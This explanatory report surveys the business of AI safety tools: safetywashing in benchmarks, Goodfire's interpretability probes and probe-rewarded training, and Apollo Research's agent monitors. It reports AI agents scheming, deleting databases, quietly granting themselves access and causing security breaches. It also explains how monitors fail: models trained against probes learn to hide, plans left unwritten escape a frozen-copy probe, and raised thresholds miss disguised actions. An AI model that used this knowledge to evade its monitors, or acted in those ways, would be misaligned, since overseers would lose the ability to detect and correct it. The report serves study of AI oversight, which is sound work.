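|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks and similar attacks (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

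For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general ability. A developer could train a larger model, score better on those tests and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. They called this safetywashing, and thought companies had an incentive to do it when the public or regulators were paying attention. Researchers had a similar incentive when they applied for grants.

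Small choices in a test's design can greatly change what it measures. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is whether a model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. One measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the other had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score can improve when a model knows more answers, even if the model is no better at judging its own confidence.

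Researchers can instead test one model with and without a new safety method, so that general ability hardly changes. Ren and colleagues accepted that this works in principle, but said researchers tend to stop doing it once a test becomes popular. Their own method also has limits. A high correlation doesn't prove that ability alone caused the improvement, because a company that can afford a large model can probably afford more safety training too. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is any good.

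The models in the study are now old, and the figures may have changed as developers adopted new training methods. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements when training methods change. Later evidence fits their result on sycophancy, at least loosely. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, and Cheng and colleagues found plenty of flattery in the newer models they tested.

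The study offers some support for buying filters. In 2024 more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, so customers who paid for protection weren't buying something the next model would obviously include for free. Demand for monitors that catch invented answers is less secure, because accuracy tends to improve with ability. Companies may still have plenty of use for these monitors if they give better agents longer and riskier jobs.

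Businesses have less reason to pay for protection from some of the other problems in the table. A shop loses nothing if the model behind its chatbot contains too much information about dangerous viruses, because any harm would fall on other people. The shop's customers may even like a sycophantic chatbot. Raindrop's software might detect that an upgrade had suddenly made an agent more flattering, but an agent that had always flattered people would look normal.

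### What AI companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies published rather little research on how their products fail in use, which suggests that commerce does not always favour present-day problems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability.

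They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in actual use, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578) matched. These totals include all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, and the counts divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

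About 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. But the companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the collection on moderation and filtering, although filters were among the main safety products that businesses were buying.

The study blamed commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may help someone sue it or give competitors useful information. Researchers who worry about existential risk tend to look for danger in the model itself, so they pay less attention to how a hospital or bank uses it. Both explanations are plausible, but the study could not separate them.

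Hallucinations and other errors of accuracy made up about 1.6% of the companies' papers, twice the universities' share. Misinformation made up about 0.5%, a third of the universities' share. One would expect this pattern if customers' interests influenced research, because customers notice errors in the answers they get, while misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't customers. However, the comparison rests on only 24 company papers about accuracy and eight about misinformation.

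A count of papers also misses work that companies do privately. A developer might spend heavily on its own filters and publish nothing about them, and a start-up like Lakera could learn a great deal about attacks without writing a paper. Commercial incentives may therefore encourage companies to build tools for present-day problems but discourage them from publishing what they learn.

Strauss and colleagues wanted AI companies to share records of how their systems behave in use. Approved researchers would see limited samples with privacy protections, auditors would see more, and the law would protect companies that took part. Monitoring companies such as Raindrop now handle such records for their customers. But the records can contain health data and payment details, and businesses have been buying filters largely to keep that kind of information from leaking.

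## Goodfire: selling tools that look inside models, 2024 to 2026

Most of the filters and monitors that businesses bought check text, such as what a user typed or an agent wrote. Goodfire, which Eric Ho co-founded after his 2023 post on safety start-ups, sells tools that examine what happens inside a model. Interpretability began as research with no obvious buyer, so the company had to find out what anyone would pay for.

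### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model changes these numbers, which researchers call activations, before passing them on. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that Goodfire has often used, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

Activations contain much of the information the model has computed about the text, such as whether "Paris" is a city or a person. But each number in them usually has more than one meaning, and might be high for city names, apologies and some kinds of computer code.

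A probe is a small classifier that looks for one thing in the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation (h) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

To build a probe for street addresses, a researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through the model and adjusts the probe's weights until addresses score high and everything else scores low. The model doesn't change. The probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only what someone has thought to label.

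A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Goodfire's version for Llama turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 "features". It scores every feature, keeps only the few highest, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from those few with as little error as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to match something a person can recognise, such as legal language. Safety researchers hoped the features would reveal things nobody had thought to look for.

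### The first products

Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024. Its *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes the company's first public preview, which let people chat with a small Llama model, strengthen or weaken the model's features, and see how its answers changed.

The company then released Ember, an interface that let programmers find features in a model and adjust them from their own software. Goodfire released the sparse autoencoders behind Ember as open source in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic.

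Ember suited people who already wanted to look inside a model, but most businesses don't. One of Goodfire's first large customers wanted help with an ordinary privacy problem.

### Finding personal data for Rakuten

Rakuten, a Tokyo company with 44 million monthly users in Japan, began working with Goodfire in 2024. People sometimes typed personal details into Rakuten's AI agent. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* says Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails before the messages reached the outside companies that supplied its models.

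Goodfire described the constraints on the job in a technical account in October 2025. The filter would run on every message, so it had to be fast and inexpensive to run. Missing an address was much worse than raising a false alarm. Many users wrote in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train on real users' details or see Rakuten's live data, so it had to train the filter on messages made up by a language model and hope that the filter would also work on real ones, which varied more in length and format.

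Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside Rakuten's main model only so that probes could read its activations. The probes labelled each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email or none of these. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* compares the probes with several alternatives.

| Method | How it finds personal data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on sparse autoencoder features | Reads Llama's activations after the autoencoder has split them | Best of the probes, above all on real messages; Rakuten deployed it |
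| Probe on raw activations | Reads Llama's activations directly | Fell much further on real messages |
| Attention probe | Reads activations or features, weighing several tokens together | Held up better than the raw probe but worse than the winner |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | A much smaller language model trained for this one task | Equalled the winner on exact matches and beat it on partial ones |
| Llama as a judge | Answers a written instruction to find the data | F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the winning probe on the same model |
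| GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | Answers the same kind of instruction | Similar accuracy at about 10 or 500 times the cost |

An F1 score combines the share of personal data a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A filter with no false alarms could score 96% while missing nearly 8% of the data, and Rakuten cared most about misses. Goodfire therefore reported the catch rate separately, and the winning probe also had the highest catch rate of the probes.

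The jump from 51% to 96% is striking because both figures come from the same model, Llama, whose activations contained information that it failed to give when asked. Safety researchers hope that a deceptive model's activations might likewise show what its answers conceal. But Llama had nothing to conceal, and small models are often bad at following detailed instructions. A model that was hiding something might be much harder to read.

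DeBERTa, a small model that Goodfire trained in the ordinary way, did at least as well as the probes the company was selling. Goodfire admitted that people shouldn't use its probes for some purposes, but argued that probes are easier to extend. A company that later wants to detect bank details can add another probe at almost no running cost, without retraining a whole model and risking its performance on existing tasks. That could matter to a business with dozens of compliance rules. Rakuten's decision is therefore good evidence that the probes were practical, but it does little to show that the job required looking inside a model.

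In its work for the customer, Goodfire was surprised to find that sparse autoencoders gave probes an advantage, because earlier studies had mostly found none. It hadn't yet worked out why, but it suggested several explanations, including the large gap between made-up and real messages, the Japanese text and its use of a smaller autoencoder than other teams. On English text alone, the raw probe did better. Researchers choosing a convenient dataset would probably have picked real, labelled examples in English, and might never have seen the difference. Mawby and Landes expected customers to bring this kind of discovery.

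### DeepMind's test without a customer

In March 2025, seven months before the Rakuten account, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders and got the opposite result. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) says the team had put a lot of work into the method without knowing whether it worked. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the results against, so the team chose a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability and compared the method with simpler ones.

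They chose to detect harmful intent, including in requests disguised with jailbreaks. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts run through Google's Gemma 2 9B model, then tested them on 3,850 others with different sources and jailbreaks. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

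A linear probe was close to perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did worse. Probes that combined five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to do well. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

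The autoencoders helped in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting those differences instead of harm. The researchers fixed the data, so the linear probe couldn't rely on the formatting either.

DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved on to other work, including studying models deliberately built to deceive. Disappointing results from other groups contributed to the decision. The team still thought the method promising for investigating puzzling behaviour in models, and didn't abandon it.

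Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was unfair. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at sorting prompts, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it needs to find. He expected interpretability to be more useful where nobody can collect such examples. For instance, it is hard to assemble data that separates a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it thinks people believe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on many results, and that if the method were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

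Marks has a point about which tasks matter for safety, but the DeepMind researcher's reply is hard to dismiss, because many teams had looked for practical uses and few had found any that beat simple methods.

DeepMind's team had much of the discipline that people expect customers to impose. It picked a concrete job, compared its method with a simpler alternative and changed its plans when the alternative worked better. It could also choose a job fairly closely related to dangerous misuse, whereas Goodfire's customer wanted to find phone numbers. But the team ran this test only after investing heavily in sparse autoencoders, and a paying customer would probably have asked much sooner what the method was good for.

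### From reading models to training them

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, doesn't mention Ember. It describes a "model design environment", a platform that Goodfire uses for its own research and sets up for customers, working alongside them. The company had begun with an interface for any interested programmer. Now it wanted a few selected partners, and was selling something closer to its joint project with Rakuten.

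Goodfire offered to do two kinds of work with the platform, one of which was scientific discovery. A model trained on biological data can learn patterns that no scientist has noticed, and interpretability might reveal them. Goodfire studied a model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biological signs for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's other partners included the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation.

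These customers have a strong reason to look inside a model because it contains the knowledge they want, whereas a business that only needs correct answers can just check them. Work for customers who want that knowledge could fund better tools and train people to use them. But a model of disease has no incentive to hide information, so success there is weak evidence that the same tools would catch a scheming model. Goodfire still studies such questions, and in June 2026 it published research on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested.

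Goodfire's other kind of work, training, was much more controversial. Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist and a former DeepMind researcher, set out the plan in its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath proposed "intentional design", in which developers would see what each piece of training data would teach a model and then choose which lessons it learned.

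McGrath's example was a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath measured how strongly the training update pushed on each feature of a sparse autoencoder. The update strengthened features for maths and pirate speech, as well as features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could use this list to keep the improvement in maths and discard the pirate speech.

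Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model learns it another way. McGrath wrote that other algorithms avoid this problem. He also conceded that developers could fix pirate speech by ordinary means, such as rewriting the texts. The approach would be more valuable for lessons that nobody anticipates. Other researchers have shown that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways.

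### What the hallucination figure measured

In its main early demonstration, Goodfire halved the hallucinations of Google's Gemma 3 12B by training the model to fix claims it had invented. The reward came from probes, whereas RLHF uses a model of human preferences.

One set of probes flags a claim that looks invented. The model then retracts or corrects the claim, and another probe scores the fix. *Features as Rewards* (2026) gives the reward as a product:

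reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

Because the terms are multiplied, an incoherent or off-topic fix receives little reward even if the probe scores it highly. An untrained copy of Gemma scores the first two terms.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, and each fix cost about one-ninetieth as much as having another language model judge it. Goodfire's published examples come from LongFact++, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers. For every 100 claims the original model invented, the trained model invented about 90 before any corrections. Placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it removed another 35, because the model could then avoid building on its earlier mistakes. The corrections themselves resolved a further 13, which left 42.

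So most of the gain depends on running the probes while the model answers. A customer might not care, since the probes take so little compute that they could run all the time. But Goodfire's funding announcement credited the result to "interpretability-informed training", and the figures are much better evidence for monitoring than for training.

### Why training on a measurement can spoil it

Suppose a manager reads the staff's emails and fines anyone who mentions looking for another job. The fines give staff a reason to leave it out, so within a month nobody mentions it and the manager can no longer tell from the emails who is about to leave.

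A probe can fail in the same way. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can improve its score either by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally, and the developer sees the same clean reading in both cases. Some safety researchers call training against a probe "the most forbidden technique", because it can destroy the tool they would need to discover that something had gone wrong.

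The danger depends on what else the developer can check. If a hallucination probe stopped working, people could notice by comparing the model's claims with an encyclopaedia, but a probe for scheming might be the only evidence that a model was scheming.

McGrath agreed that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. Goodfire addressed this by running the scoring probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy processes the text that the trained model produces, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Training can alter those activations only by changing the text. McGrath reported that this held up over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations.

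This is encouraging for faults that appear in the text. The method would help less if a model planned something without writing about it, since the frozen copy would have nothing suspicious to read. The Goodfire experiment was also a fairly mild test, because the model's own tendency to invent claims changed by only about 10%.

Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the details. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and built a probe that could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, performance collapsed. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers could choose robot movements that scored much higher on sparse autoencoder features, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks. Both systems were far smaller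 than commercial models, and neither experiment copied Goodfire's method, but they show that a probe can predict success very well and still be a poor target for optimization.

Goodfire also proposed that developers use one set of interpretability tools during training and hold back a different set for the final check. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas the final check happens once and can use slow, thorough methods. McGrath acknowledged a weakness in this plan. The most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models store information, so if training taught a model to store something in a way that broke those assumptions, the model could get past both sets.

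Critics discussed the plan at length online. One pointed out that choosing which parts of an update to keep works only if people understand all the parts, because otherwise the unwanted lesson moves into the parts they don't understand. Another participant, who took no position on Goodfire, thought the general idea could be sound because human brains seem to contain a reward tied to internal beliefs. People feel rewarded when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, and compassion usually lasts a lifetime. This is a reason to keep studying the idea, but it doesn't show how to build such a reward safely.

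The sharpest disagreement was over the ordinary cycle of training, testing and adjusting models. McGrath considered it slow and crude, while one critic saw it as among the best available assurances that developers weren't training models' internals to look good.

McGrath said he would endorse using the technique in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only with a strong solution for keeping an independent check. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. His critic welcomed both statements and thought the research worth doing, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, because a company that had raised money to sell a technique might be slow to accept evidence that the technique was dangerous. The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising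 a company, and had kept some of them secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details but said that the company's default paperwork no longer included such agreements.

In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the same ideas to predict how a set of training data would change one of Ai2's open models, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes. Correcting the data is much less likely to make the tool's measurements unreliable than rewarding the model for scoring well on them, because the model doesn't train directly on the tool's output.

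### Frontier developers as customers

McGrath's conditions matter most if frontier developers buy the technique. His critic assumed these developers would be among Goodfire's main customers, but McGrath thought this very unlikely, for commercial reasons.

Any frontier developer would want exclusive use of a technique that improved its models. Goodfire would then have only one buyer, and would need an enormous payment to make up for losing the others. But a developer asked to pay that much would have a strong reason to do the work itself, especially since the work was close to what its own staff did best. The techniques would also probably require major changes to the developer's training system, so Goodfire could hardly install them without revealing how they worked.

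The critic agreed that the technique would be hard to keep secret, but thought a developer would be more likely to start with a partnership and then buy the whole company. Owning Goodfire would remove the obstacles of exclusivity and secrecy. The critic also couldn't see how investors expected to make their money back except through frontier models, where most of the money was. McGrath said that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits.

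McGrath didn't entirely rule out selling to frontier developers. He thought Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools, which seemed almost certainly harmless, or limited techniques that were good for alignment. If Goodfire ever found a method it trusted, it would be useless unless somebody applied it to the models that mattered. He admitted he hadn't worked out how that would happen.

### OpenAI's approach

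In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its staff struggled to understand why. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times about buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

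In 2023, the researcher who tried to sell interpretability suspected there would be no ideal customer until AI did something really bad. OpenAI's interest fits that prediction well.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied individual neurons at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in a post that researchers had misinterpreted the apparent complexity inside neural networks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives his example of a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. He found that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cars and cats share, though researchers had taken its behavior as a sign of hopeless complexity.

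Some researchers were thrilled, but Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Goodfire followed with measurements from language models. testingthewaters (2026) praised and summarised this work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In one type of model, for example, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. The writer regretted that nobody outside the frontier developers could tell whether the findings applied to those developers' models.

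If Cammarata is right, researchers may need sparse autoencoders much less, because the neurons would be readable without them. Goodfire was publishing research that could make its own early technology obsolete, which suggests it is willing to follow the evidence. OpenAI's interest doesn't prove the idea is correct, since a company in a crisis might reasonably pay for a small chance of an answer.

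Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relayed reports that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to work inside the company. Researchers quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the assessors would get much less access than Altman had promised.

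Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, and will publish some of what they learn. Their role differs from an inspector's because the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

McGrath had underestimated how soon a frontier developer would want Goodfire's services. His critic correctly predicted that a developer would try to buy the company, though he may have wrongly assumed that Goodfire would sell. Under the arrangement, Goodfire's own staff operate the tools, which also avoids the problem of installing a secret technique in someone else's system.

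Monitoring a training run is much safer than rewarding a model for passing a probe, but it still carries some risk. If Goodfire's tools show something worrying, OpenAI's researchers will presumably change the training and look again. After enough rounds, they could end up with a model that still has the problem but in which the tools no longer detect it. A few dozen changes made by people are far less likely to cause this than millions made by an algorithm, so the tools should stay informative for longer. McGrath's idea of holding some tools back would also help, provided that OpenAI's researchers don't see the results from those tools until training is over.

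## Apollo Research's case for selling safety tools and its safeguards, 2026

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, began as a non-profit. In 2023 its head, Marius Hobbhahn, warned about the ways safety companies drift. On 20 January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation (PBC) and began building a monitor for coding agents to sell. Hobbhahn still considered drift a serious danger, but he had come to think that in a few kinds of safety work, especially monitoring, customers would want roughly what safety required.

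### Why Apollo became a company

Until then Apollo had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a smaller project. Apollo Research (2026) gave mainly practical reasons for leaving. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo doubted that a non-profit could meet it. It also thought safety tools were far behind what frontier systems needed, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

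Apollo Research planned to sell first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents, and then adapt its tools for a wider market. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes an early working version of a system that searches millions of agent logs and returns the few most likely to show a particular failure. Later products would monitor teams of agents, and eventually whole companies of agents. In such a company, a badly chosen incentive might teach the agents to hide their mistakes from each other, much as it does with people.

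### What Hobbhahn wanted to sell

Hobbhahn published his own argument, *The case for AGI safety products*, on the same day. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can automate safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He was less confident that his argument would hold for far more capable systems.

He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes AGI systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. Almost any safety company would say that of its product, so his three further requirements matter more. The seller should have a clear hypothesis about why the product will still help when AI reaches the level of AGI. The product should speed up safety work more than AI progress in general. Improving it for customers should also make frontier AI safer. A company that tested shops' chatbots could make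 money for years without meeting this last requirement.

Hobbhahn thought five fields could qualify: evaluation tools, monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security. His examples included Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company, which sets standards and provides insurance for frontier AI risks. He compared these fields to solar power. Universities were the right place for solar research while the main obstacle was the science, and companies took over when it became manufacturing and adoption. He thought researchers in some parts of AI safety could now learn at least as much from the market as from traditional research.

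### Will the lessons carry over?

Hobbhahn said that nearly the whole question came down to transfer, and he argued for it in two steps.

He first considered whether work on today's models would transfer to AGI. He expected the first systems that could automate research to be larger versions of current ones, trained much more intensively on long tasks. They would have better memory and might keep learning on the job, but their basic design would be the same, so much of today's work should remain useful. Software for running evaluations barely depends on how a model works inside. A monitor might also keep working if a model's reasoning became unreadable, because the model would still have to act through code and other ordinary software. To delete a database, for example, it would still have to send a command to do so.

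He said his argument depends on this assumption and should not convince people who think safety mostly needs a theoretical breakthrough.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's own scientists gave a reason for caution. They reported that models look better behaved when they are reasoning about oversight, and they expected detection to get harder as models become more aware of their situation. They made evaluations their second priority, behind a more basic study of how scheming arises, because evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". This narrows Hobbhahn's claim but doesn't contradict it, since a tool can still work on a new model even if earlier results obtained with it don't apply to that model.

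The other step was applying work on customers' problems to AGI safety. Hobbhahn conceded that the two sets of problems mostly don't overlap, but he thought they did when both needed the same method. A well-calibrated monitor, for example, is fairly easy to adapt to a different kind of failure. They also overlap when the solution to an everyday problem works on the dangerous one. A company that limits which files each employee can open is protecting itself from thieves and dishonest staff, and the same limits would restrain a misaligned model. Everyday failures are also common, so a team working on them quickly learns whether its methods work.

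He believed the overlap had grown since late 2024, when researchers began to observe "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, including scheming. He wrote that ordinary users sometimes ran into them too, and cited a coding agent on the platform Replit that deleted a database. That is a weak example of such failures, because an agent can delete a database through carelessness.

### Scale and timing

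Hobbhahn expected much safety research to be automated, with AI systems designing, running and improving evaluations, or attacking models around the clock. This would make computing a major cost. He guessed that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it became Apollo's largest expense within a few years. Conjecture raised about $10 million in total in its first year. Philanthropists could cover these costs, and he wanted them to fund work that produced only research. But he thought venture investors usually moved faster, which would matter to a team that had shown its method worked on a small scale and needed only more computing.

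Hobbhahn pointed out that the IT security market is about 5 to 10% as large as the IT market and thought AI safety might be a similar share of the AI market. This is close to Eric Ho's 2023 guess, but the agreement is little extra evidence because both men reasoned from cybersecurity. Hobbhahn also thought the figure could be far lower if alignment turned out to be easy, or far higher if safety became the main limit on AI.

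Hobbhahn argued that people who care about catastrophic risk should work on safety products, even if these are lucrative, rather than leave them to companies that only want profit and work on something the market neglects. He thought that a market for AGI safety would take years to appear unless somebody created it, and that the people who understood the subject mostly worked at non-profits and frontier developers. His main reason was that a purely profit-driven firm reacts to the failures its customers report. If it waited for customers to ask for protection from sabotage by their own agents, it would get its first enquiry after the first sabotage, which would be too late if the sabotage was catastrophic.

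Events in 2026 partly contradicted Hobbhahn on timing. Security firms were already buying start-ups that filtered and tested models, and monitoring companies such as Raindrop and Pretxt raised money that year. A market for monitors evidently could form without Apollo. But these companies mostly advertise protection from outside attackers, broken rules and agents that make mistakes. Hobbhahn's argument still looks strong for the separate problem of agents that deliberately evade their monitors.

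### When selling would be a mistake

Hobbhahn wrote that AGI safety products are "an actively bad idea" if customers' demands do not match what reduces extreme risks, because the new incentives pull people towards less useful work.

He ruled out some fields altogether. There is no market for theorems about how an ideal agent would reason, so a company founded to sell theory would soon have to change its product. He said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center should probably not be run for profit. He also excluded most work on AI governance. Consultants might help a company manage its risks or advise a government, but he thought governance was too hard to turn into a product. Some good research could bring in modest revenue but never grow fast enough to interest investors. He suggested doing such research in a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making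 division of a larger organisation.

Even in suitable fields, a company could get "pulled sideways". Hobbhahn gave three examples:

- A company sells safety evaluations to frontier developers. The developers also want tests of their models' abilities and practice environments for training them, and these make more money.
- A company builds safety monitors, then finds that the same software can analyse how capable an agent is. That is more profitable, so the work shifts.
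- A company makes tools for frontier developers, who turn out to be too small a market. It ends up serving ordinary businesses, with no good reason to think the work will transfer.

The last of these resembles his warning from 2023. The first two are worse, because the company would be helping to make AI more capable. Its cosine in the formula for speed and direction could then turn negative, meaning that it would be moving away from its goal.

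Hobbhahn admitted that he was worried about motivated reasoning. For almost every choice of profit over safety, he wrote, someone can argue that it will be better for safety in the long run. One of his examples was the argument that building monitors for non-safety failures teaches a company to build better monitors in general, which is close to Apollo's own plan. He said such arguments can be true, but that it's really hard to tell when they are.

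Apollo could test this by deciding in advance what result would count as failure. It could keep two sets of test cases, one of ordinary accidents and one of agents concealing what they do, and score every version of its monitor on both. If two years of customer feedback greatly improved the first score but not the second, the founders would have to admit that little was transferring from accidents to concealment.

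A commenter on the post thought Hobbhahn was being too careful. The commenter wrote that many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so founders should first find something that sells, then come back a year later with more money and a bigger team to build the safety product. Conjecture tried something similar but never seems to have reached the second stage.

### Do better monitors speed up AI?

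Another commenter was considering building safety monitors, but worried that they might really be "things that make AI more reliable for using in a commercial context". Without them, perhaps businesses would use less AI and developers would earn less from it. The commenter suggested asking whether the capabilities team at an AI company that cared about safety only as far as profit required could just as well build the product.

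Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would probably make AI applications more effective, since safety problems were holding some of them back. But he judged the benefit high and saw very little harm in helping ordinary companies write software faster. He said this was unlikely to advance the most capable models, because developers already had hundreds of people working on that full-time and Apollo's monitors weren't designed for it.

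The commenter then gave a stronger version of the objection. A monitor can speed up the development of frontier models just by making them more useful to paying businesses, even if it makes them no smarter. That added usefulness makes the next model more profitable to build and an investment bust less likely. And the hundreds of people Hobbhahn mentioned were not all working on monitors.

Apollo probably increases the use of AI only slightly, because businesses that want a monitor can already buy one elsewhere. But if its customers would otherwise have bought a rival's monitor, Apollo also hardly reduces the number of everyday accidents. Its contribution to safety then has to come from something its rivals wouldn't have done, such as catching agents that hide what they are doing, or publishing what it learns.

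The commenter saw one large benefit of that sort. A widely used monitor might collect many of the real, reproducible examples of misalignment that researchers badly need. But these examples may contain customers' private code. Hobbhahn had also listed access to real-world data as a reason for selling products. Yet when Apollo Research launched its monitor, Watcher, it promised that customers could run the software on their own machines, so that sensitive logs never left their control. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but each one that chooses it leaves Apollo's researchers with less data to study.

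### How a customer can weaken a monitor

A reasonable request from a customer could make a monitor worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day. The monitor scores each action by how dangerous it looks, and holds any action that scores above a threshold until a person has checked it. If 0.1% of harmless actions score above the threshold, the staff get about 1,000 false alarms a day but have time to check only 50. So the customer asks for a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, and the seller raises the threshold.

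To see the drawback of this, suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve. The scores of plain failures, such as a careless deletion, follow a second curve of the same width, centred four standard deviations higher. The standard deviation measures how spread out a curve is. The scores of disguised failures, which an agent has tried to make look routine, are centred only two standard deviations above those of harmless actions.

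| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Plain failures flagged | 82% | 54% |
| Disguised failures flagged | 14% | 3% |

The monitor flags about a third fewer plain failures and about four-fifths fewer disguised ones. The drop is larger for disguised failures because they closely resemble harmless actions, and the seller has just set the monitor to ignore more of what looks harmless.

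Given the time its staff have, the customer is safer with the higher threshold. If the staff had kept the original threshold and checked a random 50 of the 1,000 alarms, they would have found only about 4% of the plain failures and fewer than 1% of the disguised ones.

The seller could also meet the same request by improving the monitor until plain failures scored 4.8 standard deviations above harmless actions instead of four. That would cut false alarms to 50 a day and still catch 82% of plain failures. But it might take months of research, while anyone can raise a threshold in an afternoon. The customer sees 50 alarms a day either way and has no particular reason to pay more for the research.

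Customers also won't learn how well a monitor works just by using it for longer. If an agent deletes a database, people notice and ask why the monitor didn't prevent it. But when the monitor misses an agent quietly giving itself more access than it needs, nobody notices the missing alarm because that day's list looks like any other, and the customer renews the contract.

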